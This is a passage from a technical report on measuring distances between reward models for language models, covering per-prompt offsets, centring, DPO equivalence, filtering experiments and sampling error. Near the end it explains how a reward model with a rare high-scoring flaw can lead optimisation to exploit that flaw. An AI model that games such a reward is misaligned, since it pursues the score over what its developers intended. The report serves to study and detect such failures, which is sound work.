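The factor with c(x) cancels, as in the first section, leaving the optimal policy for r with a penalty of β/a. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty. In the earlier example with two equally probable responses, the optimal policy produced the better response 73 percent of the time with scores of 3 and 0 and β = 3. It does the same with scores of 1 and 0 and β = 1.

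EPIC and the STARC metrics ignore scale. This suits a developer who tunes β separately for each reward model, for instance to reach a chosen KL divergence. But if the developer keeps β fixed, reward models that differ only in scale can lead to different behaviour, which these metrics don't measure.

Tuning β can't correct a scale that varies between prompts. Suppose one reward model spreads its scores ten times as widely as another on maths questions, but equally widely on poems. Training on the first model amounts to training on the second with a tenth of the penalty for maths and the full penalty for poems. Tuning β also can't correct a change in the relative gaps between scores. With three equally probable responses and β = 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to probabilities of 9, 24 and 67 percent, while scores of 0, 1 and 4 lead to about 2, 5 and 94 percent. No value of β would make the first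 set of scores produce the second policy, though best-of-n treats the two sets alike.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and standardises their scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Demir and colleagues point out that GRPO therefore doesn't need scores to share a scale across prompts. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 5, 5.01 and 5.02. A prompt whose responses score almost the same can thus influence the policy as much as one whose responses score very differently, even if the small gaps are mostly noise.

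GRPO is still sensitive to the relative gaps. It turns scores of 0, 1 and 4 into −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37, so training now discourages the middle response. Standardising also does not correct a reward model that favours different kinds of response under different prompts. Demir and colleagues give the example of a reward model that favours a warm tone when the prompt names one demographic group and a direct list when it names another. A policy trained on it would learn to answer differently depending on which group the prompt names.

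### The equivalence class behind Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define equivalence for reward models over text. Two reward functions r and r′ are equivalent if

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

for some function f of the prompt alone. The paper's two lemmas state that equivalent reward functions give the same preference probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model, and that they have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. The first result also covers the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two responses.

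The converse of the second lemma also holds when β is fixed and the starting policy gives every response some probability. Taking the logarithm of the optimal policy and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x).

Two reward functions with the same optimal policy share the first term on the right, so they can differ only in the second term, which depends only on the prompt.

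Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this equation to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But β · log Z(x) is an offset, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, and the developer can use β · log(π/π₀) as the score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class contains a reward function of this form. To find it, one subtracts from each score

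β · log Σ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ), summed over all responses y.

This works as a canonicalisation, like those of EPIC and STARC. For the boiling-point prompt in the first section, one reward model scored the two answers 3 and 0, and the other scored them 7 and 4. If these are the only possible responses and are equally probable under the starting policy, then with β = 1 both pairs become 0.64 and −2.36. However, the result depends on β and the starting policy as well as on the reward model.

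The equivalence class also assumes that training can give any response any probability. Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing one probability usually changes others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that this makes the class wider. Let δ(x, y) be the difference between two reward functions, ρ(x) the frequency of each prompt, and ∇π₀(y | x) the rate at which the probability of y changes as each parameter moves away from its starting value. When β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point, the two reward functions lead to approximately the same trained policy if

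Σ ρ(x) · δ(x, y) · ∇π₀(y | x) = 0, summed over all prompts and responses.

Every offset satisfies this condition, because the probabilities of the responses to a prompt always sum to one, so their changes sum to zero. Other differences can satisfy it too. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one parameter θ and three responses, whose probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. A small increase in θ from 0 raises the first probability, lowers the second by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. Rewards of 1, 2 and 0 therefore train the policy in nearly the same way as rewards of 1, 2 and 5, although best-of-n would pick the second response with the first set of rewards and the third response with the other.

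A distance could ignore all such differences, but which differences qualify depends on the policy's current parameters, so the distance would apply only to that policy. Removing only offsets is safer for KL-penalised training. It can make two reward models look further apart than they are in practice, but it never treats two models with different optimal policies as equivalent.

### Combining several reward models

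Developers sometimes combine several reward models, for example by averaging their scores, so that an error in one model has less effect. If each model m has its own offset c_m(x) for prompt x, the average score changes by the average of these offsets. This change is the same for every response to x, so it doesn't affect comparisons between those responses. Differences in scale do affect them, because a model with widely spread scores will dominate the average.

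The minimum is a more cautious choice than the average, because a response needs a good score from every model. But with the minimum, adding a constant to one model's scores can change which response wins. Suppose one reward model gives responses A and B scores of 3 and 0, and another gives them 1 and 2. Both the average and the minimum favour A. Subtracting 5 from both of the second model's scores doesn't change its preferences. The averages become −0.5 for A and −1.5 for B, so A still wins. But the minimums become −4 for A and −3 for B, so B wins, because the second model's score is now the lower one for both responses.

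Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that offsets make both the minimum and the median meaningless. Their solution was to add a small penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss for each pair,

η · ( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )².

Because the penalty depends only on the sum of the two scores and the Bradley-Terry loss only on their difference, even a small η can fix the offset without pulling the scores together. For example, scores of 3 and 0 become 1.5 and −1.5. Reward models trained on ratings don't need the penalty, because the ratings fix the offset. In experiments with groups of five reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum of the models' scores worked worse overall than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation.

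### Selecting responses across prompts

Filtering a pool of responses to many prompts depends on the offsets. A filter that keeps a fixed share of the pool is unaffected only by an increasing transformation that is the same for all prompts. With a fixed cut-off, even adding the same constant to every score changes which responses pass. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set cut-offs that kept 30 percent of the responses to one half of their HelpSteer prompts. The same cut-offs kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half, and 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2 for five of the six reward models.

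Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that subtracting each prompt's average score made a filter worse on HelpSteer, with the losses of 0.07 to 0.33 helpfulness points described in the first section. If the offsets were arbitrary, the subtraction should have improved the filter. Their protocol, Poolwise, judges a reward model by the external ratings of the responses it selects from a pool, and reports accuracy within prompts separately. The pool held four responses to each of 378 prompts, and one annotator had rated each response from 0 to 4. Keeping 30 percent of the pool left 454 responses.

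They estimated each prompt's average score from twelve separately generated responses, six from each of two small language models. Subtracting this average never changes the order of responses to the same prompt, so any change in quality comes from how many responses the filter keeps for each prompt.

| Reward model | Training data | Share of selection replaced | Mean rating, removed | Mean rating, added | Change in mean rating |
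|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B | Pairs | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.148 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.066 |

These losses are large compared with what a filter can gain. Random selection gives a mean rating of 2.83, selection by raw scores gives 3.20 to 3.33, and selection by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. For the first model in the table, centring removes about three-quarters of the improvement over random selection. The losses appeared at every retention rate tested, from 10 to 70 percent.

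Centring does this damage because it removes a prompt's average quality along with its offset. If the score is r(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x), where q is the response's quality on a scale that all prompts share and c is the prompt's offset, then the average that centring subtracts is q̄(x) + c(x). In the HelpSteer pool, 26 percent of the variation in human ratings lies between prompts, so a good filter should keep more responses to some prompts than to others. After centring, the filter kept 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst-rated.

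Removing only part of the average didn't help. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the fraction to subtract on one half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. The best fraction was zero in every case but one, where it was a tenth. They also fitted a formula with separate weights for a prompt's average score and for each response's distance from it. This changed the mean rating of the selection by between −0.011 and +0.018, with no clear improvement.

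They repeated the test with two other pools, IFEval and RoSE. In IFEval, a program checks whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. Centring lowered the share of selected responses that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. RoSE is a collection of news summaries rated by how much of the important content they cover. The estimated effect there was negative for five models and slightly positive for ArmoRM. Two language models prompted to rate helpfulness, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, were also used to select HelpSteer responses. Centring lowered the mean rating of the responses they selected by 0.10 and 0.22 points, respectively.

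Centred scores therefore suit comparisons for best-of-n or reinforcement learning but not for filtering, because two reward models at a distance of zero after centring could select very different training sets. A developer comparing filters should keep the offsets and compare how the two models rank the whole pool.

### Teaching a model the level of its scores

The centring test changed the scores of finished models. In the training experiment described in the first section, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether training could make the levels more useful. They trained models with the correct average ratings, with averages swapped between prompts, or with no average term. The swapped averages are an important control because they still fix the offset but tie it to the wrong prompt's ratings.

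The models trained on correct averages selected better responses than either alternative at both model sizes and with all five random seeds. The table shows their advantage in mean rating on 1,123 new prompts, with 95 percent intervals.

| Model size | Advantage over swapped averages | Advantage over no average term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.122 (0.067 to 0.180) | 0.095 (0.050 to 0.139) |
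| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.111 (0.062 to 0.157) | 0.118 (0.072 to 0.160) |

A second experiment used 6,667 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2 for training and the HelpSteer pool for testing. At the larger size, the models trained on correct averages selected responses rated 0.078 points higher than those trained on swapped averages, and 0.180 points higher than those trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. This comparison is less controlled because the models also differed in how well they ordered responses to the same prompt. When each model picked the best of four responses to each prompt, the advantage over swapped averages was only 0.021 points, with an interval that included zero. Most of the gain over swapped averages therefore seems to come from comparisons between prompts.

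The models learned from HelpSteer2 averages even though its ratings show almost no systematic difference between prompts. With two responses per prompt, some pairs happen to contain two good responses and others two bad ones, so a model can learn from their averages what good and bad responses look like in absolute terms.

The study's main pool is small, and RoSE and IFEval differ from it in subject, source of responses and measure of quality all at once, so comparing them with it can't show which difference matters. The size of the loss depends on which language models write the extra responses. The three pools used to test centring don't include HelpSteer2, where average quality hardly differs between prompts and subtracting averages might do less harm.

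They also did not show that better selection leads to a better language model. They trained policies on data filtered by raw scores and by centred scores, with just under half of the examples in common, and found no difference. Each policy won 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the model it was trained from. This was a weak test, however, because the two language models used as judges gave consistent verdicts on at most 27 percent of prompts when the order of the responses changed.

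### Where the information in the offset comes from

Pairwise training does not determine a reward model's offset for each prompt, but the trained model still has one. In a simple reward model, the score might be the sum of one term computed from features of the prompt and another computed from features of the response. The prompt term cancels in every comparison, so training never changes its weights. Training does change the response term. For example, if annotators prefer answers without factual errors, the model may learn to subtract 3 points for an error. When both responses to a prompt contain errors, it will then subtract 3 points from both, although no comparison required low scores there. Adding 3 points to both scores would fit the data equally well, but nothing in training makes the model do so.

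In a neural network, the two parts mix, so accidental effects can also enter the level. HelpSteer2 gives a rough idea of their size. Differences between prompts account for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the six models' scores, but an estimated −1 percent of the variation in the human ratings (interval −11 to 10 percent). Every released reward model tested scored responses to longer prompts lower, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations on average, although annotators rated responses to long and short prompts about equally.

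An increasing transformation of all a reward model's scores can change the share of variation between prompts without changing the selection, so a large share doesn't prove that the model is a poor filter. A better test is whether the levels follow human judgement. The correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 in the first section use the same four responses for the model's average and the annotators' average. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used two responses for the model and the other two for the annotators, the correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves correlate at only 0.38, so the models' levels carry a fair part of the available information. When one fixed instruction replaces every prompt, the correlations using all four responses fall to between −0.03 and 0.15, although the scores still cluster by original prompt.

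*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) finds that a prompt's expected score is predictable for two reward models, which it calls somewhat surprising, and offers two possible reasons. Preference datasets usually contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so using a single scale across prompts may help a reward model generalise to new ones. Some responses, such as refusals, may also receive low rewards in the training data whatever the prompt. The paper uses the predictions to choose which language model should answer each prompt. An offset that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect that choice, because all the candidates answer the same prompt, so success at routing doesn't show that scores are comparable between prompts. A prompt's expected score can also be predictable without being useful, for example if the reward model gives long prompts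 lower scores.

A more direct approach is to train on a signal with an absolute level. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) uses about 186,000 examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with language models. A language model classified the user's next message by level of satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. After discarding unclear cases, Peng and colleagues numbered the remaining levels from 1 to 4 and trained the reward model to predict the probability that the label exceeds 1, 2 and 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these three probabilities, which is the expected label. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8. Adding a constant to every score would make the predicted probabilities wrong, so the loss determines the offset.

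Peng and colleagues report that WildReward is significantly better than conventional reward models at predicting, across different conversations, whether users will react well or badly. In the Poolwise test, however, it filtered responses no better than models trained without this aim. The HelpSteer responses it selected had a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of the other six models, and centring lowered this by 0.165 points. This may be because satisfaction also depends on the user. People who ask difficult questions may complain more often about equally good answers, and a model trained on their reactions would learn this tendency as part of the level.

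## Computing the distance step by step

For KL-penalised training with a tuned β, a distance should ignore only per-prompt offsets and one overall scale factor. Before computing it, a developer has to choose whether to treat a whole response as one action, as this report has so far, or each token as a separate action.

### One action or many

In the token-level description, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard RLHF mixes the two descriptions. The reward model scores complete responses, so the score comes only at the final token, but the training algorithm treats every token as a separate action.

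Token-level shaping adds Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the reward for the first token, Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) for the second, and so on. There is no discount factor, because RLHF typically doesn't use one. Over a response of T tokens, the intermediate potentials cancel and the additions come to

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The starting state s₀ is the prompt x. If every finished text has a potential of zero, shaping adds −Φ(x) to the response's total reward, an offset that depends only on the prompt. For example, suppose the potential is 2 for the prompt, 5 after the first token, −1 after the second and 0 at the end. Shaping then adds 3, −6 and 1 to the three token rewards, which adds −2 to their sum.

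The potential must be zero for finished texts. A finished text contains both the prompt x and the response y, so a potential that could vary there could add any function of x and y to the score, making all reward models equivalent. Rafailov and colleagues therefore set the value of all finished texts to zero in their main theorem.

The converse also holds, though the argument here is not from their paper. Suppose two sets of token rewards have totals that differ by c(x) for every response to x. Let Φ equal −c(x) at the prompt, and at each token add the difference between the two rewards. Each partial text has only one history, so this defines Φ everywhere, and Φ is zero at the end of every response. The two sets of rewards therefore differ only by shaping, which means that the token-level and whole-response descriptions give the same equivalence classes. For example, a score of 3 for a three-token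 response could be split into token rewards of 1, 1 and 1 or of 0, 0 and 3 without changing the equivalence class.

This depends on using potential shaping as the rule for tokens. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule, which treats two sets of token rewards as equivalent if they differ by any function f of the prompt and the preceding tokens. In that paper's method, adding f leaves the probability of each next token unchanged, because f is the same for all the candidate tokens. But adding f can change the total reward by different amounts for different responses. If f is 10 after the opening word "No" and 0 everywhere else, a two-token response that begins with "No" gains 10 and one that begins with "Yes" gains nothing, which could reverse the choice in best-of-n.

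The token-level description can show where in a response a score comes from. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The token rewards of a model trained with DPO identified the altered words. This detail would help a developer find out why two reward models disagree, but it isn't needed to measure how much they disagree.

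### Transitions between unrelated texts

EPIC is hard to apply to tokens because its canonicalisation uses the average reward for moving from s′ to a state S′ that it draws independently of s′. With text, s′ might be a half-finished answer about the boiling point of water and S′ the first line of a poem about rain, and no token leads from one to the other.

Nearly all the pairs EPIC would use are impossible transitions like these. Every partial text has only one possible predecessor, the same text without its last token. A set of 1,000 different partial texts has a million ordered pairs, so at most 1,000 of them, or 0.1 percent, are possible transitions. In the ten-by-ten grid from the section on reinforcement learning, nearly 4 percent of pairs were possible transitions.

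The learned reward functions that Wulfe and colleagues tested return a number for an impossible transition, but a reward model for text takes a single text as input, so it cannot represent a jump between two texts. The developer would have to invent a way to do so, for example by pasting the poem after the answer, and the distance would then partly measure how the two models score pasted text. Nyanhongo and colleagues describe the rewards of unrealisable transitions as possibly undefined, which fits this case better than "unreliable".

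DARD doesn't fully solve the problem. Its last term pairs two texts. The first is the current text plus a randomly chosen token, and the second is the current text plus the actual next token and one more token. The second continues the first only if the random token matches the actual next token.

VAL does work with tokens, since it only needs V(s), the average final score when a fixed policy completes the partial text s. But it needs this average after every token. With 8 completions for each partial text, a response of 300 tokens would require about 2,400 completions. Adding up the canonical rewards of all its tokens also makes the intermediate averages cancel, which leaves

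r(x, y) − V(x).

This is the response's score minus the average score for its prompt. Treating the whole response as one action gives this value directly.

### From EPIC and VAL to centred scores

When a reward model scores whole responses, the state is the prompt x, the action is the response y, and the episode ends after that action. Neither Gleave and colleagues nor Skalse and colleagues designed their formulas for this case, and the reduction below is a new derivation from those formulas.

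EPIC corrects the reward with three averages, two of which it multiplies by the discount factor γ. Nothing follows the response, so γ can be 0, and EPIC then only subtracts the average reward on leaving the current state. The score depends only on the prompt and the response, so what remains is

r(x, y) − E[ r(x, A) ].

EPIC as defined draws the action A from one distribution for all states. For text, this would mean scoring responses written for other prompts, such as poems, as answers to the question about boiling water. The developer should instead draw A from a distribution of responses to the prompt x, which is a variant of EPIC. Offsets still cancel, because adding c(x) to every score for x also adds c(x) to their mean.

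VAL subtracts V(s), the fixed policy's average return from the current state, and adds γV(S′), its discounted average return from the next state. There is no further reward after the response, so V(S′) = 0. The current state is the prompt x, and V(x) is the policy's average score on that prompt, so the result is r(x, y) − V(x). VAL needs no adjustment because a policy already chooses its actions according to the state.

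Both methods therefore reduce to subtracting the prompt's mean score under the chosen distribution of responses. The result, the centred reward, is positive for responses that score above that mean.

The two methods also agree in their remaining steps. A STARC metric can divide each centred reward by its Euclidean norm and take the Euclidean distance between the results. If the correlation between the centred rewards is ρ, this distance is √(2 − 2ρ), exactly twice the Pearson distance, so the scale of 0 to 2 in the robot-arm test corresponds to 0 to 1 here. Skalse and colleagues prove a general form of this identity, which requires both rewards to average zero over the distribution used for the correlation. Centring guarantees this if the developer centres and correlates on the same distribution. EPIC allows two different distributions, but Skalse and colleagues warn that using them breaks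 some of its theoretical results.

### The procedure

To estimate the distance between reward models A and B, a developer can proceed as follows.

1. Choose N prompts and sample k responses to each, where k is at least 2 and the same for every prompt.
2. Score every response with both models.
3. For each model separately, subtract from each score the model's mean score for that prompt. Call the results ã and b̃.
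4. Compute the within-prompt correlation, with each sum running over all responses to all prompts:

   ρ = Σ ã·b̃ / √( Σ ã² · Σ b̃² ).

5. Convert it to the Pearson distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

With 2,000 prompts and 8 responses to each, this takes 16,000 scores from each model. EPIC's general estimator needs far more queries. In their standard setting, Gleave and colleagues compared each of 32,768 transitions with another 32,768 samples to estimate its averages, which took just over a billion reward queries. The calculation for text needs fewer because all responses to a prompt share one mean.

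The square root in the last step stretches the scale near zero. A correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22. Readers used to correlations may therefore overestimate the disagreement at a distance of 0.2.

### Why raw scores give the wrong answer

The next example uses three reward models, two prompts and three responses to each prompt.

| Model | Scores, first prompt | Scores, second prompt | Centred scores, both prompts |
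|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 11, 12, 13 | −1, 0, 1 |
| C | 3, 2, 1 | 13, 12, 11 | 1, 0, −1 |

A and B differ only by an offset of 10 on the second prompt, so they lead to the same policy. B and C order the responses to both prompts in opposite ways. Without centring, A's six scores deviate from their overall mean of 2 by −1, 0, 1, −1, 0 and 1. B's deviate from their mean of 7 by −6, −5, −4, 4, 5 and 6. The products of these deviations sum to 4, and the squares sum to 4 for A and 154 for B. The correlation is therefore 4/√(4 × 154), or 0.16. The same calculation for B and C gives 146/154, or 0.95.

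| Pair | Raw correlation | Raw distance | Centred correlation | Centred distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.16 | 0.65 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.95 | 0.16 | −1 | 1 |

The raw distance puts B much closer to the model that contradicts it than to the model equivalent to it. Larger offsets make this worse. If B and C both score the second prompt 100 points higher than the first, instead of 10, their raw distance falls to 0.02.

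Correlating raw scores is a special case of a measure that Gleave and colleagues tested as a baseline, Episode Return Correlation. It takes the Pearson distance between the total returns of whole episodes. With text, an episode is one prompt and one response, its return is the score, and its starting state is the prompt. For episodes that end, Gleave and colleagues show that shaping doesn't affect this measure when all of them share the same starting and final states. They also prove that it can take any value when the starting state varies. The idea is that a large enough difference in potential between two starting states swamps everything else. If both reward functions have the same large difference, the correlation approaches 1. If the differences have opposite signs, it approaches −1. (In the second case, the proof as printed applies the same potential to both functions, which would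 give 1 again, but opposite potentials repair it.)

Both extremes can occur with text, and B and C are an example of the first. An example of the second is a pair of models that order the responses to each prompt identically, but one scores responses to the second prompt 10 points higher than those to the first, and the other scores them 10 points lower. Their raw correlation is −0.95 and their raw distance is 0.99, although they are equivalent.

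Gleave and colleagues found that the baseline gave reasonable results in two simulated tasks where all the reward functions had similar shaping. In one of these, it even showed that rewards for running and for backflipping were more alike when both favoured the same direction, which EPIC missed. They still advise against relying on it alone. It is poorly suited to reward models for text, since much of the variance in their scores can lie between prompts. Suppose half of the variance lies between prompts for both models. If the models agree perfectly within prompts but have unrelated prompt offsets, their raw correlation is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if they have identical offsets but unrelated scores within prompts. Only the first pair would train the same policy, yet both pairs have a raw distance of 0.50.

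A plain correlation is enough when there is only one prompt. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses one to evaluate CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. The true reward is high if the agent has reached its goal and low if not, and EPIC reduces to the Pearson distance between these labels and CLIP's scores. Each comparison concerns a single goal, so any constant in CLIP's scores applies to every image and the correlation removes it.

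### One scale for all prompts, or one for each

The procedure above centres each prompt's scores separately but uses a single scale for all prompts, so prompts with widely spread scores count for more. This suits KL-penalised training, where tuning β can correct a scale factor only if all prompts share it. Alternatively, each centred score can be divided by the standard deviation of the scores for its prompt. If every prompt has the same number of responses, this is equivalent to computing a correlation for each prompt, averaging the correlations, and converting the average to a distance. This version suits GRPO, which standardises scores in the same way.

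Either version can give the larger distance. Each row of the table lists one model's centred scores for three responses to a maths prompt and three to a poetry prompt, then the other model's scores for the same six responses.

| Maths prompt | Poetry prompt | Distance, common scale | Distance, scale for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 1) and (−10, 0, 10) | (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1) | 0.34 | 0 |
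| (−10, 0, 10) and (−10, 0, 10) | (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) | 0.10 | 0.71 |

In the first line, the models agree on the relative gaps for each prompt, but one of them puts ten times as much weight on maths. No single value of β would make them train the same policy, so 0.34 is the relevant distance for a developer who uses a KL penalty. In the second line, the models contradict each other completely on poetry, but the distance on the common scale is only 0.10 because the scores for maths are ten times as far apart. That figure is badly misleading for a policy that will mainly write poems. Reporting the distance separately for each type of prompt would reveal the disagreement without changing the scale.

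Scaling each prompt separately gives tiny gaps, which may be noise, as much weight as large ones. GRPO has the same weakness. If all the responses to a prompt score the same, the standard deviation is zero and the developer has to leave the prompt out.

With only two responses to each prompt (k = 2), the separate scale for each prompt discards the size of the gap between their scores. Each prompt then has a correlation of 1 if the models score the same response higher and −1 if they don't. If the models agree on a share p of the prompts, the average correlation is 2p − 1 and the distance is √(1 − p), so this version of the distance is pairwise agreement on another scale. Two models that agree on 80 percent of pairs are 0.45 apart, whatever the size of their score differences.

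### The same distance from pairs

A developer can get the common-scale distance without computing any means. For each prompt, the developer draws two responses independently from the same distribution and takes the difference between their scores under each model. Over many prompts, the correlation between the two models' differences equals the within-prompt correlation.

The proof is short and, like the reduction above, original here. The offset cancels in a difference, so A's difference is ã − ã′ and B's is b̃ − b̃′. The average product of these is

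E[ (ã − ã′)(b̃ − b̃′) ] = E[ ã·b̃ ] + E[ ã′·b̃′ ] − E[ ã·b̃′ ] − E[ ã′·b̃ ] = 2·E[ ã·b̃ ].

The last two averages are zero because the responses are independent and centred rewards average zero for each prompt. By the same argument, the variance of each model's differences is twice the variance of its centred rewards. The factor of 2 cancels in the correlation. With k sampled responses to every prompt, using the differences between all possible pairs gives exactly the same value as the procedure above.

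The distance compares two reward models on the score difference between two responses to the same prompt, which is also the quantity the Bradley-Terry model uses. Two models are close if their score differences are proportional across random pairs of responses.

Preference datasets store their pairs with the chosen response first, which can distort the calculation. Suppose one model gives three pairs margins of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1. Both models prefer the chosen response in every pair. But the usual formula for the Pearson correlation subtracts the mean margin of 2 from each margin, leaving −1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, −1. The correlation is then −1 and the distance is 1, as if the models were opposites. Including each pair in both orders, or leaving out the subtraction, corrects this and gives a correlation of 10/14, or 0.71, and a distance of 0.38.

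### Sampling error

Nobody can average a reward model's scores over every possible response, so the mean for each prompt is an estimate. Whether errors in these means matter depends on whether both models score the same responses. The following calculation is also original to this report.

Suppose a developer takes one set of m reference responses to estimate A's mean for a prompt, and another set of m to estimate B's. Let A and B be the same model, with variance σ² among its scores for the prompt. The centred score of a further response then has variance σ² + σ²/m, where the second part comes from the error in the mean. The two versions of the centred score share only the first part, because the two errors are independent. Their correlation is

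σ² / (σ² + σ²/m) = m/(m + 1).

With m = 4 this is 0.8, so the estimated distance between a model and itself is 0.32 when it should be 0. The result is the same if the variance differs between prompts. For two different models, the estimated correlation is the true one multiplied by the same factor, which moves every estimated distance towards 0.71, the value for unrelated rewards.

| Reference responses, m | Factor m/(m + 1) | Estimated distance, identical models | Estimated distance, opposite models |
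|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Adding prompts doesn't reduce the error, because the means for each new prompt have the same error. Adding reference responses does reduce it, but slowly. With m reference responses per prompt, the estimated distance between identical models is 1/√(2(m + 1)), so getting it down to 0.01 takes about 5,000 responses per prompt. The error is largest for nearly equivalent models, where it also does the most harm.

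Using the same reference responses for both models removes the problem without extra computation. If both models centre on the same m responses, the errors in their means are correlated to the same degree as their scores. The covariance and both variances then grow by the same factor, 1 + 1/m, so the correlation does not change. Identical models get a distance of exactly zero even with m = 1. The procedure above shares references automatically, because both models score the same k responses and each model's mean over those responses is subtracted from its scores. A developer can still end up with different references by subtracting stored averages from an earlier run or by generating new responses for each model.

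Even with shared references, a different sample of prompts would give a somewhat different distance, and bootstrapping estimates how much the distance would vary. Gleave and colleagues bootstrapped their distances because the errors may not follow a normal distribution. For EPIC, they repeated the whole estimate with 30 random seeds and resampled the results. For Episode Return Correlation, they resampled the episodes.

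For text, the developer should resample prompts, keeping all the responses to a prompt together. Responses to one prompt share a mean and often a subject on which the two models agree or disagree, so treating them as independent would usually make the interval too narrow. With 2,000 prompts, the developer draws 2,000 with replacement, recomputes the distance, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. If a few prompts with widely spread scores dominate the correlation, the interval will be wide, because some resamples contain these prompts several times and others leave them out. But the interval doesn't account for an error that affects every prompt. With separate sets of four reference responses, two identical models would get a narrow interval centred near 0.32.

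The number of responses per prompt, k, also affects precision. Estimating the means uses half of the information in the scores when k = 2, but only an eighth when k = 8. But more responses to the same prompts provide no information about how the models' agreement varies from one prompt to another, so a developer with a fixed number of scores shouldn't raise k very far.

Developers often want to know which of two reward models is closer to a third. They should then compute both distances on every resample and form an interval for the difference. A resample with many difficult prompts tends to raise both distances, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that shared error. The interval for the difference can therefore exclude zero even when the separate intervals for the two distances overlap.

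## Choosing the responses on which to compare

A distance between reward models is an average over sampled responses, so it depends on where those responses come from. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a developer might compare two reward models on eight of them. Optimisation then makes high-scoring responses more common, including some that the sample may have missed. The developer must therefore choose a coverage distribution, the distribution of prompts and responses on which to compare the models.

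### A reward that looks right on most samples

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to defeat their own method, EPIC. In the PointMaze task, Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, far from the start and on the other side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward. Regress is the best of the learned rewards, and the last column shows the sampling error when the true reward is compared with itself.

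| Source of transitions | Mirage | Regress | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent moving at random | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.00006 |
| Expert | 0.00005 | 0.034 | 0.00005 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 | 0.026 | 0.00004 |

Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward on the expert's transitions, and it still looks better than Regress on random ones. But a policy trained on Mirage earned −30.4, while one trained on Regress earned −5.47. Only a mixture of expert and random transitions exposes the problem, because the expert gets the agent around the wall and the random moves then take it off the direct path to the goal.

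The same thing can happen with text. Suppose reward model B matches the true reward A except on responses that contain a certain phrase, which the starting model produces once in a million responses. These responses are of average quality, but B scores them 10 standard deviations above average. If A's scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution, the distance between A and B is only 0.005, even when it is computed over every possible response. A sample of 16,000 responses would most likely contain no such response and give a distance of zero.

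Whether this flaw matters depends on how the policy is optimised. With best-of-16, the phrase would appear among the samples for about one prompt in 62,500. KL-penalised training with β equal to one standard deviation of A would produce it in 1.3 percent of responses. Halving β would raise this to 98.5 percent, and the policy would lose almost all the improvement that training on A would otherwise have brought.

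### Why uniform coverage doesn't work

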